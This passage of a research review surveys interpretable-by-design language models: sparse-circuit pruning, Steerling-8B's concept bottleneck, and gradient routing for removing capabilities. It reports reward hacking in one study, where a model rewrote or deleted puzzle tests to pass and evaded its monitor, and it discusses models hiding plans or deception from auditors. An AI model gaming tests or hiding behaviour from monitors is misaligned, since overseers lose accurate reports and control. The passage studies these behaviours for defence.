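Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Drori's procedure also differed from OpenAI's in ways that could have made the problem worse. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The OpenAI team had already conceded that their circuits fall short of the strictest standard for faithfulness, under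 which one could replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes. Still, the 16-fold figure now looks less secure than the bracket result. It may partly measure how easily an algorithm can assemble a working circuit from a sparse model's parts, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with stricter pruning.

A researcher who had seen similar failures in related work replied to Drori's post with a likely explanation and a remedy. Suppose two nodes outside the proposed circuit add +5 and −5 to the score of the correct token. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit looks complete even though it omits two important nodes. Deleting only one changes the score by 5 and exposes the omission. The researcher recommends deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or having an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. The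 adversary needs some restrictions, or it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used an adversary of this kind in a method for splitting a finished model's weights into simpler components, and applied the method to a dense model with 67 million parameters. According to the forum post of the same name that announced the work, the adversary seemed important for finding the right components, which casts some doubt on most other methods of isolating circuits. That criticism applies to post-hoc research at least as much as to sparse models.

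### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid the dispute over pruning is to read the weights directly instead of looking for circuits. Weights are in some ways natural to read, because each one connects the same two units in every context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in the Transformer Circuits Thread, explains that reading them is hard in ordinary models because, under superposition, a neuron's contribution depends on the context.

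Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried it on sparse models. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. To test a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applied, and calculated

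recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀) ,

where L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where f applies. A good description recovers nearly all the lost performance. They also restored the weight only where f did not apply, which should recover very little. To pass, a description needed at least 75% on the first test and at most 25% on the second, and it could not apply to more than half of the text. One weight in OpenAI's model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from", and its description scored 100% and 0%.

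| Model | Weights passing on one new sample of text | Weights passing reliably on ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an open dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share of reliably described weights about sixfold, a result that doesn't depend on pruning. This supports Drori's view that the sparse models may be sound even if the circuits extracted from them are not.

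The absolute rates are less reliable, since using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to 30 percentage points, though it never changed their order. The rates may also be too low, because the descriptions mostly concern a token and its immediate neighbours and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the quotation circuit tracks.

The method can reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine incoming weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable description, so an auditor could not yet use the descriptions to understand the whole model.

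### Bridges to dense models

Even if sparse models take too much compute to use in practice, they might help explain the dense models that people do use. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one and connected them with "bridges". Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate activations between the two models, and there is one before every attention block and every MLP. The models are trained so that the translations are accurate, and so that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

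Researchers can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and send the change across the bridge. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the sparse model's channel that represents the type of mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction.

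The team calls these results preliminary, and both models had only four layers. Using a bridge also loses the main advantage of building for inspection, because the auditor reads a different model that imitates the dense model producing the behaviour. Rudin's objection to imitation models still applies, but less strongly, because the bridges match the internal steps as well as the outputs and researchers can test them by intervening. To limit the computation needed, the team suggests training bridged models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal.

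### Cheaper ways to get sparsity

More recently, researchers have mostly tried to get the benefits of sparsity without training a weight-sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a finished model to make its attention sparse. The model keeps its original loss, and fewer components take part in each behaviour. The experiments mainly cover attention, and the MLPs stay as dense as before.

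In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W of a finished model with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, so that each intermediate unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model and then fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of active weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion, not counting OpenAI's original training of GPT-2.

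The circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse did little or no harm, so that circuit could not have been what performed the task. The comparison is a little unfair to sparse training. Yan and colleagues left out OpenAI's limit on activations, and they chose nodes by estimating each one's effect, which OpenAI had found much worse than its own pruning. Their sparse model also kept about a third as many weights as the dense original, far more than 1 in 1,000. They tried the method on a model with 27 billion parameters but replaced only one of its matrices.

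The factored version would be inspectable by construction if a developer deployed it in place of the original, even though the sparsity came late. Otherwise, the factors would be another post-hoc approximation of the original.

Another option is to limit activations strictly and leave the weights dense. The model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each layer, but only eight can be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy when it would fire, compared with 60% for neurons in a model with dense activations and the same loss, and 50% for guessing. The model with dense activations reached that loss with only an eighth as many neurons.

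Across 35 models of this kind, the loss roughly followed

L = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015) ,

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That would be a much lower price than 100 to 1,000 times the compute, especially since mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLPs without using every part for each token. However, the formula comes from five-layer models that write stories for small children, and may not hold for anything larger. Korznikov and colleagues also found circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but each explains a single prediction, and they tested them by switching off all the other neurons at once, the procedure that misled Drori.

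## Predictions routed through named concepts

An auditor can trace the small circuits in a weight-sparse network, but someone still has to work out what each part means. With a concept bottleneck, the builders choose and name the concepts before training, then make the model's predictions pass through them. This works well for narrow tasks where people can list nearly everything that matters. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried it on a language model with 8 billion parameters, where nobody could list every concept that matters.

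### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the modern version. One network turns the input x into concepts c, and a second turns the concepts into the answer y:

x → c → y .

One task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs. The training data needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers, so someone has to record whether each knee has spurs.

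Suppose the second network calculates severity as 0.5 + 2 × (joint narrowing) + 1.5 × (bone spurs), with each concept running from 0 to 1. For one X-ray, the first network outputs 0.8 for narrowing and 0.1 for spurs, which gives a severity of 2.25. A radiologist notices an obvious spur and changes the 0.1 to 1. The prediction rises to 3.6 without any retraining.

Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit varied between models that were about equally accurate beforehand, so a model's accuracy doesn't show how useful people's corrections will be. The benefit was smaller when the second network was linear, as in the example above.

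*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger effect for an image classifier whose bottleneck is a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class, which in effect gave the model a hint, so someone who didn't know the answer would probably help less. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for these models, points out that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check.

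### How a concept can carry hidden information

A concept that affects the answer may also contain information not covered by its label, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues, the Guide Labs team, give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If its value is 0.9 for men's sport and 0.8 for women's, the label looks right in both cases, but the second network can use the difference to infer gender. An auditor who reads only the labels would not know that gender had affected the answer.

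*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two training methods that Koh and colleagues proposed. In joint training, the two networks learn together and the first passes its probabilities to the second, so any extra information in those probabilities can help lower the loss. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. In use, however, it receives predicted probabilities, which it did not see in training.

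Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because it discards useful information that no concept covers. With a side channel to carry that information, the model gains less from encoding it in the named concepts. One language-model design also trains an adversary to remove concept-related information from the side channel.

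### The concept library in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues described it in full in August. The model starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the token it predicts with the highest confidence, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right.

No existing list of concepts was long enough for a general language model, so the team generated one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases, about 14 million of them distinct. The team grouped these phrases into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. A smaller model then marked which labels applied to each of roughly 11 billion passages in the training data.

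The names are reasonably good. In a blind test, eight people saw the words most typical of a concept and scored several possible names from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people, but the test covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, people found the words clearly recognisable as a concept in only 55% of responses. The study tested how well the names fit the text, not what the finished model does with the concepts.

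### Splitting a score exactly

Steerling has 32 transformer layers, and the last one produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers at each position. An ordinary model would use h directly to score the possible tokens. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε .

The first part, k, is a sum of named concept vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels. The last part, ε, is the unexplained remainder. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

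The model scores a token by multiplying each number in h by the corresponding number in that token's vector W and adding the products. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W .

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and W = (2, 0.5) for the token "dose".

| Part of h | Activation × direction | Vector | Contribution to "dose" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
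| "medicine" (named) | 0.9 × (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| "law" (named) | 0.2 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| an unnamed concept | 0.6 × (0.5, 1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| remainder | | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.7 |
| total | | (2, 1) | 4.5 |

If an auditor sets "medicine" to zero and leaves the other concepts alone, the score for "dose" drops by exactly 1.8. That may not explain why the model chose "dose", because the choice depends on how the scores compare. If "medicine" also adds 1.8 to the score for "patient", it doesn't affect which of the two words scores higher.

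The exactness is also guaranteed, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The parts would add up to h for any set of concept vectors, including random ones, and they would still add up if someone swapped the labels "medicine" and "baseball". An auditor needs to know whether the labels are right and how much of the score comes from the remainder.

Training is supposed to take care of both. Steerling learns to predict blanked-out tokens while also learning to detect the named concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations for a concept across the tokens in the passage:

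P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)… .

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.64 that the concept appears somewhere in the passage. Further training terms train the unnamed concepts to represent what the correct named concepts leave out, and penalise overlap between the two groups. To limit leakage, the team at first replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels, as in independent training, and gradually did so less often. They also randomly dropped parts of the remainder to make the model rely on it less.

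### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the parts that the explanation refers to take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how changing one of those parts will change the output.
3. Validity: the model has met that kind of change in training, so its response isn't just a reaction to a strange input.
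4. Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its part encodes.
5. Coverage: the parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the remainder.

The third condition is one reason Guide Labs chose a diffusion model. To find out how much a word in the prompt mattered, a researcher has to compare the prompt with a version without that word. Unlike an ordinary language model, Steerling can treat a blank as missing information, because its training included huge numbers of blanks.

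Leakage violates the fourth condition, but the first three can still hold. If "sports" also encodes gender, setting its activation to zero still changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. An auditor therefore can't rule out leakage by checking that edits have the predicted effect. A better test would be to try to predict gender from the activation of "sports" alone.

The fifth condition sets no minimum share, and all five conditions apply only to particular questions about a model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. The concept module comes after all 32 layers, so it can show that "medicine" raised the score for "dose", but not how those layers detected that the text was about medicine.

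### How much the named concepts explain

The team measures coverage with a figure they call concept contribution:

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|) .

In the "dose" example, this is 2.8/4.5, or 62%. Steerling scored 87.6% after its main training and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

Both figures include the unnamed concepts. In the example, the named concepts contribute only 1.9 of the 4.5, or 42%. Madsen and colleagues don't report a separate figure for Steerling's named concepts in their tables of interpretability results. The unnamed concepts probably contribute a good deal, since they learn to supply whatever the named ones leave out. When the team compressed the unnamed concepts' vectors in a smaller model, the combined contribution fell from about 90% to 80%.

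The measure can also hide large effects that cancel out. If one named concept adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 4.9, the named group counts as contributing only 0.1.

People can try to name the remaining concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by listing the tokens that each concept promotes most. The concepts it found include British spellings, SQL keywords, and the word "you" in six languages. This is post-hoc interpretation, but it is easier than usual because the model uses these exact vectors in its output. On the company's own measure of coherence, the unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

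Guide Labs' results on how much the remainder matters are mixed. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a design without one and reported only a small loss of performance. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that removing the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues found that training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a remainder made it considerably worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, compared with 36% for the model with a remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. The team kept the remainder for that reason.

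These results may be compatible, because it is harder for a model to learn without a remainder than to work without it once trained. But if the finished model can do without the remainder, Guide Labs could offer a stricter version in which every prediction goes through the concepts, although most of those concepts would still be unnamed.

### Whether the cost stays fixed

Madsen and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that adding concepts imposes a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. They compared four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They trained several sizes of each family at four levels of compute and fitted curves to the lowest losses. The simplest curve is

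L = a × C^b ,

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants they estimated from the results. A second formula adds a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

| Family | Exponent b | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
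| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A fixed percentage penalty would raise a and leave b unchanged. Here b changed, so the difference between the models depends on compute. Taken literally, the results suggest that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. That is hard to believe, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that the smallest models distort the results. Their smallest network has about 9 million parameters, and the concept module adds another 74 million. Such models do unusually badly, so the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast.

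The estimated floors point to the same problem. Both fell when the team added a concept module, even though such a module can hardly make text more predictable. The intervals are also very wide, especially for diffusion models with concepts, the family that includes Steerling.

The compute levels Madsen and colleagues list span a factor of 17 for the ordinary families and 31 for those with concepts, although they describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the highest level listed.

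The second formula, extrapolated from the smaller models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the team measured 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast for a model so much larger, and much better than the simple curve's 2.25. But it doesn't show how much the concepts add to the loss, because the forecast was also for a model with concepts. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, and the team reports none. Even a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute.

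The best evidence that routing predictions through concepts lowers performance only slightly comes from Ismail and colleagues, who trained three sizes of next-token and diffusion models with and without concepts. Each pair had similar benchmark scores throughout training. A large drop in performance is therefore unlikely at those sizes, but the results can't establish whether the drop stays constant, shrinks or grows in much bigger models.

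### Overhead and benchmark scores

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of these are in two tables, one for detecting the named concepts and one for their vectors, each with about 138 million entries (4,096 × 33,732). If the library stayed the same size, the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model, but Madsen and colleagues hope to expand to millions of concepts. With a million named concepts and the same design, the two tables would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling, though the team could probably compress them as it did for the unnamed concepts.

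Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. The claim that it comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute is based on these averages. It beat Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model by a few points but was 8 to 16 points behind the other four. All six models came out between 2023 and early 2025.

The gap was much wider after instruction training. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 51.7% to 55.4% for Llama 3, OLMo 2 and LLaDA, another diffusion model. These models also differ in their training data and methods, so the concepts may account for little of the gap. For the same reason, the better results before instruction training don't show that the concepts barely reduced performance.

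### Improvement with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that four measures of interpretability improved with compute: how well the model detects named concepts, how little the named and unnamed groups overlap, how much the concepts contribute, and how well the tokens each concept promotes match its label. The trends were noisy, and compute alone explained about half to three-quarters of the variation.

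Steerling's detection loss of 0.002 is particularly hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage. In one large sample, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would get a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' other detection result is more convincing. Steerling scores a passage that contains a concept higher than one that doesn't about 96% of the time.

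A language model rated how well the promoted tokens matched the labels at 3.8 out of 5 on average, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the team's scale. Interpretability that improves with model size may therefore decline during later training.

### Problems during training

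Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak during the first stage of training, ending at 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score probably fell because the training schedule blanked out more and more of the text, eventually averaging about 80%. To test this, the team continued training with heavy blanking, which lowered the score to 28.0%, and separately with an even mix of light and heavy blanking, which raised it to 41.6%. A longer second stage, with better data and the mixed blanking, brought it to 46.4%. The fall therefore seems to have come from the diffusion training, not from the concepts.

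Steering tested the concept module more directly. Near the end of the first stage, the team tried to steer the model toward 72 randomly chosen concepts, using each concept's vector. A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after stage one | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
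| Steering, after stage one | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after stage two | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. This could happen because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the vector that expresses it, and nothing in the first stage had trained the detector to respond to the added vector.

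In the second stage, the team trained the model in four short phases to respond to these additions. Steering improved on both measures, and in a separate test this training had little effect on benchmark scores. But the improved model only matched the combined score that the earlier model had reached with ordinary prompts. Steering may still be useful where prompts are unreliable, but these results don't show that the concept module gives people better control in general.

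Removing a concept can also make unrelated tokens more likely. Subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" had this effect on tokens such as "breakpoints", because their vectors pointed away from that concept. The team fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept promoted.

### Outside checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform the company built on Steerling. To its credit, the company has published the weights, and Madsen and colleagues describe their failures in detail, so outsiders have a lot of material to examine.

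Few people seem to have used Steerling for testing so far. *Can You See What's Inside?*, by the technology company Classmethod, explains the design and describes running the model on a small Nvidia computer. This shows that outsiders can use Steerling, but not that its labels are accurate. Independent researchers could measure the named concepts' share of the output, look for leakage, and test steering on concepts that Guide Labs didn't choose.

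The company's safety test shows why this would be useful. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling concepts reduced harmful responses from 80% to 29% on a set of dangerous prompts, a bigger reduction than the company got by training a Llama model on 10,000 corrected examples. But the method included copying the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response, which could work even if nobody had correctly identified what caused the harmful answer. The company doesn't report how often the method also blocks harmless requests, and says it has only begun testing the method's reliability.

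The same post says that Steerling can trace an output to "the specific training documents that shaped it". Madsen and colleagues claim less for their tool, which finds training passages that resemble the output. They say explicitly that it doesn't estimate whether those passages caused the output. A similar document may help an auditor decide where to look, but the model might have written the same thing without being trained on it.

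### What topics reveal about planning and deception

An auditor could use Steerling's concepts to find outputs worth investigating, such as a loan assessment in which a demographic concept raised the score of "decline", or medical advice influenced by an advertising concept. The auditor could also use a large remainder to identify outputs that the concepts explain poorly.

Deception would be much harder to detect. About 33,600 of the labels describe subject matter, around 80 describe tone, 38 cover demographic references, and only 8 relate to alignment. The annotating model assigned the labels by reading passages without knowing whether the writer was sincere. A concept for fraud would therefore tend to respond to a crime novel about a con artist. If a model falsely told its user that software had passed its tests, the active concepts might be software testing and a confident tone, just as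 they would be if the statement were true.

Planning is also difficult, because a concept's contribution measures its effect on the token the model is choosing now, while a plan may mainly affect later tokens. When Claude Opus 4.6 represented "rabbit" at the end of a line, the word had little to do with the line break the model was about to write. In a similar case, Steerling might have an active rabbit concept that contributed almost nothing. An auditor could also look at activations, but this would help only if the library had a suitable label. It probably has one for rabbits, but is much less likely to have one for getting a flawed change approved before a reviewer notices the problem.

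The unnamed concepts might represent such a plan, and someone might recognise it there. But Guide Labs names those concepts based on the tokens they promote, and a plan may not have a characteristic vocabulary. Steerling is also much weaker than the models whose plans worry researchers most, so it offers little evidence about where a more capable model would represent its plans.

Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually reward or penalise a model for the concepts it uses. This might reduce some unwanted behaviour, but it could also train the model to move the same information into unnamed concepts or the remainder, where an auditor would find it harder to recognise.

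## Separate parts for separate functions, and independent checks

Guide Labs needed a very long list of named concepts to train Steerling-8B. A developer worried about one capability, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, may not need such a long list. If training puts that capability in a known part of the network, an auditor can test that part on its own or delete it without understanding how it works inside.

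### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step the other way. Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a mask first, so that chosen data can change only chosen weights:

new weight = old weight − η × m × g ,

where g is the gradient, η is the step size and m is the mask. Suppose a sentence about viruses gives a gradient of 0.5 to both a general weight and a weight reserved for virology, and η is 0.1. If the mask is 0 for the general weight and 1 for the reserved one, the general weight stays the same and the reserved one falls by 0.05. Both weights still help to predict the sentence, so the reserved part can build on what the rest of the model knows about English.

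Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this to remove capabilities in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train on everything, but when the model reaches the chosen data, block or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other data to repair the damage.

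The researchers first tried routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to handle stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing removed the ability better than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as they routed more data.

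Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a seventh. After a short repair, and then retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology and only 0.03 higher on web text. The deletion did remove some knowledge of virology, but it also did a lot of damage to the model's other abilities, which the repair had to fix.

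### Selective gradient masking

Anthropic researchers and fellows made the cut cleaner a year later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, and treated the training text in three ways:

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
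| Labelled as something else | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unsorted | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved part, so that deleting it later does less harm. The third row allows for missing or wrong labels.

To test this tolerance, the team trained a 64-million-parameter bilingual model with the labels hidden on a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, and then removed Spanish from the model. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering the training data by label would have left all 144 million tokens in. The likely explanation is absorption, in which unlabelled Spanish mostly strengthens the reserved weights once labelled Spanish has made them good at Spanish. The leaked share fell as the models grew from 8 million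 to 64 million parameters.

The team then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and tried to teach it back. A model given a standard unlearning method after training relearned biology in 50 steps. The masked model took 350, as many as a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. Those steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, so the attacker was close to teaching the subject from scratch. Masking required 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

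### Many removable parts from one training run

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP for each restricted subject, and the developer can switch the modules on or off after training. One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching these on or off in different combinations gives 16 possible models from a single training run, whereas filtering would take 16 runs.

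The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.5 for virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training. GRAM closely matched filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. With half the training data unlabelled, removed subjects had an average ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. General performance stayed near the baseline for the same training compute, and the modules added at most 10% to the active parameters of each MLP.

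The retraining test, at about half a million tokens, was milder than Shilov's. GRAM resisted it roughly as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery if an attacker has much more data. The separation is also incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter model, the general weights still learned from about half of the batches on restricted subjects, because blocking all of them would have made the model learn those subjects less well. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and may never do so.

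At a much finer scale, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) made each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles removable from a model with 1 billion parameters. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 pool neurons, and the model learns from the article with only those and the shared neurons active. Two articles have on average about one pool neuron per layer in common, so switching off one article's set removes the facts unique to it and largely spares the rest. The result was close to retraining without the article, and general benchmark scores did not suffer. But each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so an auditor can't learn much from a single neuron.

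### Routing bad behaviour

Developers may also want to isolate a behaviour, such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Developers usually use a monitor to flag the cheating, then penalise it. Like penalising a model for using particular concepts, this can teach the model to do the same thing less visibly.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed this problem in an 8-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that tested its answers. The monitor could detect only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised this, the model stopped doing it but cheated on about 26% of puzzles by deleting the rule that each number could appear only once. A developer who relied on the monitor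 would have concluded that the model was honest.

They then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only for routing. Flagged attempts could update only a set of removable neurons, while other attempts updated both these and a set the model would keep. Before the removable neurons were deleted, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version where cheating was impossible. Running the model with only the removable set switched on confirmed that the cheating was in those neurons. When the model was trained without routing, deleting the same neurons left a cheating rate of about 22%.

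The missed tricks probably never developed because the model was already earning its reward with the simple one. That won't always happen. Ward and colleagues warn that undetected cheating can stay in the model if it has too little in common with the detected kind, and that useful skills can end up in the part they delete. In a test of 32-billion-parameter models on 99 tasks, theirs never cheated even when the prompt told it to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated roughly 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods produced too little cheating to compare them, and each method had only one training run.

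### Why ordinary experts don't match human categories

Many large models already have separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) ,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of a chosen expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. If the router chooses 8 of 128 experts, the model can store a great deal while doing only a small part of the computation for each token.

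Training gives the router in a mixture-of-experts model little reason to assign each expert a subject, such as biology or law. The router chooses experts separately for each token, and an extra term in the loss pushes it to use all of them about equally. Gao and colleagues point out that this balancing is for efficiency and is unrelated to meaning. If a quarter of the training text were code, for instance, a single code expert would be badly overloaded.

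Researchers disagree about what the experts do instead. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts tend to respond to surface features such as prepositions and punctuation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) labelled hundreds of experts automatically and describes them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It also found that single neurons inside experts matched single concepts better than neurons in ordinary models, especially when the router chose a small share of the experts. Some of that advantage may come from the method, which picked the best expert for each concept and tested it only on tokens the router had sent to it.

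The simplest way to get experts that match subjects is to assign each one a subject in advance. But unless the model also has a shared part, an expert trained only on biology has to learn basic English from that limited text. EMO instead averages the router's scores over each document, uses the average to select a pool of experts, and routes every token in the document to experts in that pool. Since most documents stick to one subject, groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics and code emerge without subject labels.

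Wang and colleagues trained EMO, a model of this kind with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only an eighth lowered it by 3. The same reductions lowered an ordinary mixture-of-experts model's accuracy by 10 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO scored about the same as the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%). These tests show that a group of experts is enough for a subject. To claim that the group contains the capability, an auditor would also need to remove it and find that the remaining experts can't perform the same tasks.

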